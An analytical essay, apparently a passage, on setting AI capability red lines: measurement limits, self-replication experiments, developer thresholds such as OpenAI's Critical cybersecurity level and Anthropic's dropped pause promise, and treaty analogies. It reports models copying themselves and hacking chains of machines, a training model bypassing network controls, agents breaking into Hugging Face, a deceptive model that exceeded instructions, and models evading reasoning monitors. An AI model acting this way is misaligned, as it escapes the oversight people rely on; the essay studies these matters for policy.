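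AISI reports more worrying results from its internal studies, in which novices succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and those who used it more were more likely to succeed. But AISI gives no figures for a comparison group, and the heavier users may simply have been more diligent, so Hong and colleagues' trial is stronger evidence. That trial used models from mid-2025, however, and its results appeared in February 2026. Developers can release several new models in the time it takes to run and publish such a trial. The trial also provides little evidence of what a trained biologist could do with the same models.

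METR's time horizons have a similar weakness. They are measured on self-contained tasks that a computer can grade, whereas most real jobs depend on context, other people and unwritten goals. In METR's follow-up work, models did substantially worse when people judged the result as a whole than when automatic checks graded it.

### Have AI systems already copied themselves?

In December 2024 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that AI systems had crossed one of the lines the Beijing scientists had proposed nine months earlier. The team tested two freely available models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*). They gave each model access to a computer's command line and the model's own files, told it to replicate itself on that computer, and left it alone. Llama produced a working,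 separate copy in five of ten attempts and Qwen in nine.

OpenAI and Google had tested more capable models and reported that these could not replicate themselves. Pan and colleagues thought the companies had underestimated the risk. Their own tests used slightly better planning software and models that people can run on their own machines. A copy of a model that runs only on OpenAI's computers would stop working when OpenAI switched off the original.

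A follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), reported success with 11 of 32 systems. It argues that earlier researchers tested only separate parts of the task, whereas this work tested all of it. That point is reasonable, but the task was fairly easy because the AI system already had its own files and a suitable computer, and nobody was trying to stop it.

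AISI breaks replication into four harder parts: obtaining the model's files, obtaining computing power, copying the system there, and keeping it running. Some of its tasks involve passing a bank's identity checks or buying time on a cloud provider's machines. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on 11 such tests, and by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. The tests were simplified, however, and AISI thought that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. If a system had a 60 per cent chance at each of four stages, and the chances were independent, it would complete all four in

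0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.13,

or about 13 per cent of attempts, before allowing for anyone who noticed. Models were also weaker at the later stages than at the early ones.

A third group, Shanghai AI Lab, used its own definition in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), where self-replication means putting a complete working copy onto other machines without human supervision. The lab assessed 18 models, including the two that Pan and colleagues had tested, and concluded that none had crossed its red line. Some models trained to reason step by step did cross a lower "yellow line", which serves as an early warning. An updated edition, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), added a harder scenario in which an automated process keeps shutting down parts of the system.

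In May 2026 the American organisation Palisade Research went further than any of these tests by having models break into a chain of computers. According to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, the models found weaknesses, stole passwords, transferred their own files and started copies that could attack the next machine. Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) described the work as the first known demonstration of autonomous self-replication, although the Fudan team had claimed to demonstrate it 17 months earlier. Palisade had made the target computers vulnerable on purpose, so the experiment does not show how the models would do against a well-defended network.

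These results are compatible because the experiments tested different things. Some AI systems could copy themselves on request in 2024, and by 2026 some could spread through weakly defended machines. None of these experiments showed a system surviving on the open internet while people tried to remove it. AISI counts copying as self-replication only if nobody prompted it, and in 2025 it found no evidence of a model attempting that. A government could cite Pan and colleagues to say that models had crossed the Beijing scientists' line on self-replication, or AISI to say that they had not. More accurate tests would not settle this disagreement, because the parties would first have to agree on what the line prohibits.

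### Setting the line low

Supporters of capability lines have a good reply to much of this. If a test is imprecise, governments can set the cut-off well below the level they fear and make the developer prove that a model is under it. The uncertainty then counts against the developer, who wants to release the model and is best able to reduce the uncertainty.

Under the hypothetical 24-hour limit, the rule might be that the top of a model's 95 per cent interval must be below 24 hours. Claude Opus 4.5 would have passed, since its interval ended at 20 hours 25 minutes. Mythos Preview would fail because its interval extends to 55 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would also fail, since even its lowest estimate has an interval extending to 40 hours. Some developers already do something similar by adding safeguards when they cannot rule out that a model has crossed one of their thresholds.

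The drawback of this rule is false alarms. If GPT-5.6 Sol's true horizon is 11.3 hours, the rule would keep it off the market even though that is less than half the 24-hour limit. The top of Opus 4.5's interval was about four times its best estimate. With errors of that size, only models with estimates below about 5.7 hours could pass. A developer could raise that cutoff by paying for better tests, which is one advantage of the rule.

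When most models are safe, false alarms can outnumber correct ones. Suppose regulators test 20 models, two of which are over the line. If they set the cut-off low enough to catch both, and it also catches a third of the other 18, they stop eight models, six of them wrongly. People who fear a catastrophe may accept that many false alarms. The companies, their customers and their governments would probably press for a higher cut-off, especially after several years without a disaster.

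A low cut-off can catch most models, as Shanghai AI Lab's yellow lines show. The lab placed most of its 18 models in the yellow zone for persuasion and could not rule out that most belonged there for biological and chemical risks. Yellow calls for stronger safeguards and controlled release, while only red calls for a halt, so a false alarm at yellow does less harm. But if most models cross the yellow line, it does not help a regulator decide which of them to examine more closely.

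Putting the burden of proof on developers also gives them a reason to want low scores. A company can get a low score without lying, by using basic software or giving the model little time. Outsiders therefore have to check the proof, and they may not find it convincing. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR examined part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used the model, and METR objected to the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions.

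Outside testers also depend on the company for access. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that let OpenAI review METR's findings before publication. METR reported that the review did not change its conclusions, but warned that the public should not rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

This would be harder still between rival states. A government whose company had failed a test would want to see the tasks, but the testers would have good reasons to refuse. AISI withholds the details of its most sensitive tests to prevent misuse, and a developer that knew the tasks could train its next model to pass or fail them.

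## What developers did when models reached their own thresholds

Without waiting for governments, some AI companies have set developer thresholds, which are capability levels at which they have said they will add safeguards or stop. Models have now reached several of these thresholds.

OpenAI and Anthropic published their first thresholds in 2023, and the practice spread after a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies there, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and China's Zhipu, each promised to publish a framework stating when severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company reduced them. According to a UK government press release, they also committed to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below their thresholds. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) also lists companies that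 signed later.

Tech Monitor pointed out that the signatories had no common, precise definition of the thresholds. Each company would set its own, with advice from governments and other outsiders. At the same summit, 27 countries agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, such as AI helping someone build biological or chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Companies and governments had therefore agreed that there should be limits before agreeing what any of them should be, as the signatories of the Global Call did a year later.

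### Three companies and one risk

Automated AI research is a useful test of whether the companies' lines have converged, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for it. They fear that a system able to do the work of AI researchers could speed up the development of its successors until people can no longer oversee it. The table paraphrases the thresholds the three companies published in 2025; OpenAI's are from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

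| Company | First threshold | Second threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | As useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | A superhuman research scientist, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Anthropic | Fully automates the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely | Two years of progress, at the average rate for 2018–2024, in one year |
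| Google DeepMind | Makes AI progress substantially faster than it has been historically | Fully automates any Google team working on AI, at about the same cost |

These thresholds differ. If a company's models were improving three times as fast as in 2024, and 2024 was a typical year, the company would have crossed Anthropic's second threshold (a doubling) but not OpenAI's (a fivefold increase). Whether it had crossed Google DeepMind's first threshold would depend on what "substantially" means.

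In the autumn of 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. METR's researchers believed that help from AI explained much of the increase. The estimate does not show that Anthropic had crossed its 2025 threshold, although that threshold is also a doubling. METR compared improvement in task performance with the previous year, while the threshold compares growth in effective training compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) with the average for 2018–2024.

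OpenAI's second threshold has a further problem of timing. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that both of its indicators would come too late and that nobody can measure them. The criticism of timing seems right for the indicator based on speed. If "several months" means three, a company progressing five times as fast as in 2024 would make

3 × 5 = 15 months

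of progress at the old rate before it had to conclude that it had crossed the line. The other indicator, a superhuman research scientist, could give an earlier warning, but OpenAI does not specify a test for it.

The critique proposes halting development when a model's 50 per cent time horizon reaches two months, about the time a good researcher would need to write a paper for a leading AI conference. This line is clearer, although the critique describes the number as somewhat arbitrary. Two months is about 330 hours of work, roughly 20 times the longest horizon that METR considered measurable in May 2026, so a regulator would need much longer test tasks to enforce the limit.

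### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI calls its two levels High and Critical. A model with High capability significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing it. A model with Critical capability could create a new kind of danger, and OpenAI requires safeguards during development as well, even if it never plans to release the model. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must also "halt further development" at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

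OpenAI can end the halt by writing that standard itself. The framework separately requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, but OpenAI also decides what is sufficient. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concluded that the document was not "much of a commitment" and that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities.

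The High level came into use first. In June 2025 OpenAI announced stronger safeguards because its models were approaching High capability in biology. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI applied that classification as a precaution because it did not yet have proof that the model had reached that level.

OpenAI applied the same approach to the Critical level on 7 August. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it had concluded the previous night that it could not rule out Critical capability in GPT-6 Astra, which was still in development. A model crosses the Critical threshold if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them. It also crosses it if, given only a broad goal, it can plan and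 carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets.

OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that some training and testing of Astra met the requirements, while a significant number of other activities remained paused.

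By then OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored.

On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. In expert-led tests, the model built a chain of attacks that escaped a browser's protections and ran commands on the computer. It also combined several flaws in a well-protected operating system to give an ordinary user account full control. In an internal test based on 20 recently disclosed flaws, it found and used two more that nobody had known about.

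In the same announcement, OpenAI said its safeguards were good enough to release the model. It had restarted the large training run on 28 August. It began releasing the model on 3 September, 27 days after first saying it could not rule out Critical capability. OpenAI initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers, and the public version of Astra had stronger refusals and more monitoring.

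Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its cybersecurity restrictions, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If attempts were independent and each had an 8.5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of eight would succeed would be

1 − 0.915^8 = 0.51.

Refusals are therefore not enough for a model with Critical capabilities. OpenAI also uses software to detect harmful requests and applies stricter rules to accounts it considers risky. It did not publish an estimate of how often an attacker would get past all these safeguards.

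### Did OpenAI halt?

OpenAI's conduct fits a lenient reading of its framework. The company specified stricter controls when it first suspected Critical capability, stopped the work that did not meet them, and designated the model Critical only after it considered the safeguards sufficient. On that reading, a standard governed Astra's development for as long as the model was officially Critical.

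A stricter reading is also reasonable. The framework calls for additional safeguards not only on models that have reached Critical capability but also on those OpenAI expects to reach it. On 18 August OpenAI was still implementing the new requirements, and some development continued. Someone who had read "halt further development" before August would probably have expected all development to stop until the requirements were in place.

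OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but it did not finish in time. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting the framework in August, when models were already approaching or reaching its Critical thresholds. In September, OpenAI still judged Astra by the 2025 conditions.

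Developers released later Critical models with less interruption. On 5 November OpenAI gave a few vetted customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, which it had designed to look for security flaws and work out how to exploit them. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI said its researchers had used the model to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, and its maker, Mozilla, had begun releasing fixes. This is a good argument against banning such models outright, because defenders need the same ability to find flaws as attackers.

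Twelve days later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it also rated Critical in cybersecurity. It was the company's first public model to reach the High level for AI self-improvement, the first OpenAI threshold in the table above. The 2025 framework requires only stronger security controls at that level. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, gave OpenAI credit for admitting that the model had reached the threshold but doubted that its extra monitoring and alignment checks would be enough when they mattered most. OpenAI had found in testing that GPT-6.2 Astra was sometimes better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

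### Anthropic's changed promise

In 2023, Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for helping people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI later did much the same with models at its High level.

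In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its unconditional promise to pause. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. In a prisoner's dilemma, the old promise meant accepting the worst outcome whenever a rival kept going. The new policy avoids this, but it makes Anthropic's restraint depend on how far ahead of its competitors it is.

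Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay published on 30 November 2026 that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a few months is not a significant lead, the revised policy would almost never require Anthropic to pause.

Nevertheless, in the same essay he announced that Anthropic would delay the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the initial stage, in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. He said the company would use the time to improve security and alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. He said no specific incident had caused the decision, and he did not attribute it to a model crossing a threshold. The delay would continue if the work was not satisfactory by January.

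Amodei also proposed that governments block companies from training or deploying models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He wanted all leading developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build more capable ones, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Anthropic would wait 14 days, with exceptions for work on safety, security and alignment. In nine months, Anthropic dropped its own promise to pause and asked governments to impose limits on everyone. This makes sense for a company that would accept restraint if its rivals did too but does not want to sacrifice much alone. The change also suited Anthropic's commercial interests, so the essay is not strong evidence of the company's motives.

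### Stopping because of a threshold or an incident

Most of the interruptions in 2026 followed something a model had done, or came so soon after such an incident that it is hard to tell what caused them.

| When | Stated reason | What stopped |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems | OpenAI research runs that could execute code or reach the internet |
| From 7 August | Astra might have Critical capability | Work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements |
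| Before 18 August | Both of the above | Reinforcement learning on OpenAI models intended for release, for two weeks |
| Until 28 August | Both of the above | OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run |
| From 20 September | A model in training bypassed network controls | Training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models, for 11 days |
| Late September | Poor results in alignment tests | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
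| From November | A higher standard of safety | Pretraining of Anthropic's next model, for at least six weeks |

OpenAI's accounts of the two-week pause differ slightly. On 18 August it gave both the Hugging Face incident and Astra's possible Critical capability as reasons. In September it described the pause as a response to the incident. Both may have contributed, since an escape from a test environment is more alarming when the next model may be better at breaking into computers. Nobody can therefore use this pause to measure the effect of the threshold alone.

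A model's access to the internet, rather than a new capability rating, prompted the broadest halt. On 20 September, a research model in training gained limited access by exploiting a flaw in the set-up of the system that looks up internet addresses. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The company later built a control system that can stop research models from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order.

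OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra was also based on the model's behaviour. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was more prone to deception than earlier ones and more likely to go beyond what it was supposed to do. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave similar reasons. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

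There may still be an indirect link to the capability threshold. A tendency to exceed instructions matters more in a model that can break into well-protected systems, and OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against a model's own unauthorized actions as well as human misuse. But OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it considered Critical and well behaved, and withheld a successor that behaved worse. Its 2026 release decisions seem to have depended more on behaviour than on capability.

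A developer can still use a model it decides not to release. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that some unreleased models had become harder to control and might never reach the public, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). Anthropic responded that keeping a system inside the company does not eliminate the risk. This applies especially to automated AI research, since a company could use an unreleased model to build the next one.

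### Did rivals change course?

No company appears to have announced that it changed its plans because another reported crossing a threshold. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks after OpenAI designated Astra as Critical. Amodei had called for a slower industry ten days before that release, but this was a general appeal, not a response to a competitor's result. Rivals could have taken OpenAI's announcement as evidence that they were falling behind.

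The Seoul commitments do not require a company to act when another company crosses a line, and OpenAI's framework says that OpenAI may lower its own requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm what the rival has done, announce the change publicly, and conclude that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The exception is a sensible way to avoid restraint that would achieve nothing, but it means that one company's carelessness can lead another to relax its safeguards. OpenAI's announcements about Astra in August and September do not invoke the exception.

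On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders acknowledged in *People must remain in control of the future* that they were making safety decisions without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards. They wrote that the September pause had come at "a real competitive cost". They also proposed shared capability thresholds based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A company would have to show that it could reliably monitor a model's behaviour before crossing the first threshold. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) notes that the proposal built on an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had asked developers to agree on the measures.

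Perplexity would give the companies a common number, which their existing frameworks lack. But a perplexity limit is a proxy, because a model with low perplexity may still be unable to attack a power grid or deceive its users. When the proposal came, two and a half years after Seoul, the earlier commitments had not produced the shared thresholds that governments said they would develop.

### Safeguards or moved goalposts?

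Supporters of developer thresholds can point to what OpenAI did before anyone had reported serious harm caused by Astra. It published an unwelcome finding before it was certain, restricted its own researchers, and limited access to its most advanced cybersecurity tools. OpenAI had also named the level in the framework in advance, so its evaluators did not have to persuade their colleagues that this kind of capability mattered.

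Critics can point out that OpenAI and Anthropic both changed their promises to halt development. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from December 2023, allowed further development only of models that scored "high" or below after safeguards. The 2025 version called for a halt until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. When Astra approached the threshold in 2026, OpenAI continued some development and announced another revision. Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause at about the time when keeping it could have become expensive.

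The change in OpenAI's wording is smaller than it looks, because the 2023 rule applied to a model's score after safeguards. OpenAI could therefore have continued to develop a model with Critical abilities if its safeguards brought the score down. OpenAI also applied the 2025 definition of Critical cybersecurity capability to Astra without raising the threshold. It kept the threshold but left itself considerable freedom over how to respond when a model crossed it, much as governments have kept the 1.5°C goal while accepting an overshoot.

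The charge of moving the goalposts therefore fits Anthropic's promise to pause better than OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold. Anthropic could reasonably defend the change by arguing that stopping alone would give the lead to less careful developers, but that was also true when it made the promise. After the revision, competitors have less reason to expect the next unconditional promise to last.

The evidence on OpenAI indicates that crossing a threshold led to safeguards and delays of a few weeks, but did not keep a model off the market. Someone who wanted thresholds to give engineers time to prepare could be fairly satisfied with this. But the companies themselves decide when the danger has become tolerable, so the result should be less satisfying to anyone who understood the Seoul commitments as a promise to stop at a dangerous level of capability.

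### What outsiders cannot check

Most of this record comes from the companies. *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw its original schedule or will see the day pretraining starts. The post says some delay probably occurred, because Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in the documents for its stock market listing in October, and false statements in such documents carry legal risk. But outsiders cannot tell how far the company would have got without the delay, or whether it would have needed some of the time for engineering anyway.

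They also cannot easily judge how much a delay costs a developer. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced the postponement. Index funds had to buy the shares that day because the company was joining several global indexes, so the rise does not show that investors liked the delay. But it makes the announcement poor evidence that Anthropic sacrificed anything.

Outsiders cannot tell that a model has crossed a threshold unless the company reports it. They know OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, but they cannot rule out that an earlier internal model, at OpenAI or elsewhere, had reached the same level. A company that discloses its results may look more dangerous than one that tests less or withholds its results.

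Outside testing helps with some of this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists alignment tests by AISI and by Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception in AI systems. AISI also examined how well people could monitor the model. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, part of the same critique of OpenAI's self-improvement threshold, says that outside bodies tested OpenAI's models for biological and cybersecurity risks but not for self-improvement. OpenAI formally decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, even where outsiders run the tests.

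Jackson thought that scrapping GPT-6.1 Astra was a good decision but that a private company should not make it. Amodei has proposed mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed organisations, and independent evaluators inside AI companies with nearly the same access as employees. These evaluators could check the date of a delay and look for unreported threshold crossings. They would still need an agreed standard for deciding whether the safeguards on a Critical model were sufficient, and OpenAI's 2025 framework left OpenAI to set that standard.

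## Which AI limits come closest to the ones that coordinated states

A government that announces a limit should expect others to look for a way around it. In *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (2015), the American political scientist Dan Altman treats an international crisis as a contest in which one side sets red lines and the other takes as much as it can without crossing them.

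The challenger's usual tool is the fait accompli. *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence* (Altman, 2018) illustrates it with an armed robber and a wealthy man. The robber can shoot the man and take his wallet, or threaten to shoot unless he hands it over. He can also attempt a fait accompli by grabbing the wallet and betting that the man will not fight to get it back. Russia made the same kind of bet when it seized Crimea in 2014. By Altman's count, states have seized islands 36 times since 1918, and only the Falklands seizure led to a war.

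Two-thirds of land grabs since 1918 targeted a grey area, such as an ambiguous stretch of border or an island between two countries. Altman found that grey areas make it easier to gain territory without provoking a war.

This depends on the other side's reluctance to fight. In 1999 Pakistani troops occupied positions near Kargil, on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir, without openly using force. India attacked as soon as it detected them, and Pakistan had to give up its gains. A review in South Asian Voices concludes that Altman's theory largely fails to explain conflicts between India and Pakistan, because both are willing to use force. Governments facing a rival's AI project would probably be more hesitant, since stopping it by force could mean attacking data centres in a nuclear-armed state.

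### Four weaknesses of a red line

Altman traces these openings to four weaknesses. A red line can be arbitrary, imprecise, incomplete or unverifiable.

Nothing sets an arbitrary line apart from the points on either side. The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran to enriching uranium to 3.67 per cent. Iran raised enrichment to about 4.5 per cent in July 2019, a year after the United States had left the deal, then to 20 per cent in January 2021 and 60 per cent that April. Israel and the United States did not bomb the enrichment plants until June 2025.

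Parties can interpret an imprecise line differently. Israel promised in the 1960s not to be the first to introduce nuclear weapons into the Middle East. When American officials asked in 1968 what "introduce" meant, the Israeli ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, suggested that a weapon nobody had tested or announced did not count, which would have let Israel build a bomb without breaking its promise.

If a limit covers only some of the routes to a capability, states can take another. In the 1970s the United States pressed France not to sell Pakistan a plant for extracting plutonium, and France withdrew from the sale in 1978. But Pakistan made the material for its first bombs by enriching uranium in centrifuges instead. SALT I had the same weakness because it limited launchers but not warheads.

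If compliance with a limit cannot be verified, a party can break it without being detected. Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted regular inspections of the sites it declared, but inspectors uncovered its large secret uranium enrichment programme only after the 1991 Gulf War.

Stating a line clearly makes it less imprecise but doesn't fix its other weaknesses, and Altman calls a clear declaratory policy "no panacea". He often prefers a tripwire, such as the Western troops in West Berlin, whom Soviet forces could not have attacked without risking a much larger war. The nearest equivalent in an AI agreement might be a foreign inspector stationed in a data centre. To break the agreement there, a government would first have to deceive or expel the inspector, and an expulsion would alert the other parties.

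### Five candidates

The table compares five possible red lines, drawn from the campaign's examples and from treaty proposals. It assesses them using the weaknesses Altman identifies and the questions from the opening section. It leaves out the question about what follows a breach because governments have not agreed on a penalty for any of the five.

| | Human control of nuclear launch | No autonomous weapons without human control | No unauthorized self-replication | No biological-weapons capability | Ceiling on training compute |
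|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it arbitrary? | No | No | No | Yes, it needs a cut-off | Yes |
| Is it imprecise? | Somewhat | Yes | Yes | Yes | Slightly |
| What does it leave out? | AI advice to the people who decide | Targets that a person approves without thinking | Harm done by a single copy | Every other danger | Better algorithms and data |
| Do the parties mean the same line? | The US and China probably do | No | No | No | No, they have no agreed number |
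| Does it imply clear duties? | Yes | Only with a better definition | Partly | Only with an agreed test | Yes |
| Can others see a breach? | No | Rarely | Sometimes, afterwards | Only by testing the model | Mostly, with access to data centres |
| Would it survive a breach? | Doubtful | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly | Probably |

### Who decides to launch

Human control of nuclear launch is the AI limit that most resembles Schelling's "no gas" rule. After Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, the White House reported that they had affirmed "the need to maintain human control" over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States had made a similar commitment in 2022.

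The Lima wording contains no number to bargain over, but the word "decision" leaves some room for interpretation. A president may have only minutes to respond to a warning of attack. The statement permits AI systems to detect the attack, judge how reliable the warning is, and recommend a response. In September 1983 Soviet computers reported that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. If Petrov's successors could check such a warning only by asking another machine, a human would still make the decision, but with less to base it on.

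Outsiders cannot check whether a state keeps humans in control of its nuclear weapons, because states guard their command systems closely. This may not matter much, since few leaders would gain anything by giving up that control. The main exception is a government that fears a surprise attack would kill its leaders before they could respond. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to retaliate in that case, but as far as outsiders know, even Perimeter left the last step of a launch to officers in a bunker. Both parties to an agreement on human control would probably keep to it whatever the other did, so their agreement is weak evidence that they could accept a limit that requires them to give something up.

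### Autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The talks work by consensus, so one government can block an agreement. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 to hold more consultations in New York. According to Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who leads the French Center for AI Safety, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged the Security Council in September 2025 to support a legally binding ban by 2026 on lethal systems that operate without human control.

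Governments that endorse human control don't all mean the same thing by it. In 2018 China supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but defined them as weapons that, among other things, nobody could stop once they had started, which few armies would want. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that level may vary from one weapon to another.

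A complete ban on autonomous weapons would also cover some already in service. The Phalanx gun, which navies have used since 1980 to defend ships, can detect and shoot at an incoming missile without waiting for a person. The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people, along with those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. A ban on targeting people would be simpler than requiring a certain level of human judgment, and it would still allow most uses of Phalanx.

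Even this line would be hard to enforce. A software update can turn a remotely piloted drone into an autonomous one that looks the same to an inspector. Armies also have a strong reason to make the change, because an enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot. States therefore face something much closer to a prisoner's dilemma over autonomous weapons than over nuclear launch.

Suppliers might restrain governments to some extent. In February 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his staff that he would rule out AI for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons, the same red lines that had brought Anthropic into conflict with the Pentagon. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) pointed out that if Google and others did the same, the Pentagon would find it much harder to replace Anthropic's model. But one capable supplier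 without such a rule could meet the Pentagon's needs.

### Self-replication and biological weapons

A ban on unauthorized self-replication is less clear-cut than it sounds, because much depends on who can authorize a copy. Cloud services start extra copies of a model automatically when demand rises, and AI agents can start other agents to share their work. Once a company has published a model's files for anyone to use, almost any copy might count as authorized. Researchers already disagree about whether AI systems have crossed this line, because they define replication differently.

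Governments could make the line easier to enforce by turning it into a duty to keep a model's weights in one place. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest using strong security to stop the weights from leaving a data centre and monitoring that data centre closely. Inspectors could examine this security before any weights got out. This would not work for openly published models, whose weights are already on many machines.

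For biological weapons, negotiators can start from the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which prohibits countries from developing, producing or stockpiling them. But the convention largely judges work on germs and toxins by its purpose, since a laboratory may grow a dangerous virus to make a vaccine. A limit on AI capabilities would have to apply to a model regardless of what its users intended, and the same model might help both vaccine makers and terrorists.

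The convention also has no inspectors. The Soviet Union, which had helped to draft it, ran an enormous secret biological weapons programme for years, which Russia admitted in 1992. The prohibition survived, but it had not stopped one of the states best able to break it.

A red line on capabilities would at least address the danger directly. Scher and Thiergart describe how two governments might check each other's models without revealing their secrets. The test would run in a sealed part of a chip that accepts only code both governments have approved. The chip could also confirm that the tested model was the one its owner used. But existing chips may not withstand attack by a well-resourced state, and secure chips would not reduce errors in the tests.

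### A ceiling on training compute

Training compute is the closest thing in AI to a warhead count, because each party can work out its own total and compare it with a numerical limit. It is the number of arithmetic operations (often called FLOP) used to train a model, and it depends on how many chips a developer runs, how fast they work, and for how long.

Several laws already contain such numbers. The table also includes two limits that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). MIRI is an American organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence.

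| Rule | Operations | What happens above the number |
|---|---|---|
| European Union's AI Act | 10^25 | The law presumes systemic risk; developers must notify regulators, evaluate the model and report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Developers must report critical safety incidents, and the largest must publish a safety framework |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Similar duties from January 2027 |
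| Draft agreement, monitored threshold | 10^22 | Training needs approval and monitoring |
| Draft agreement, strict threshold | 10^24 | The agreement prohibits training |

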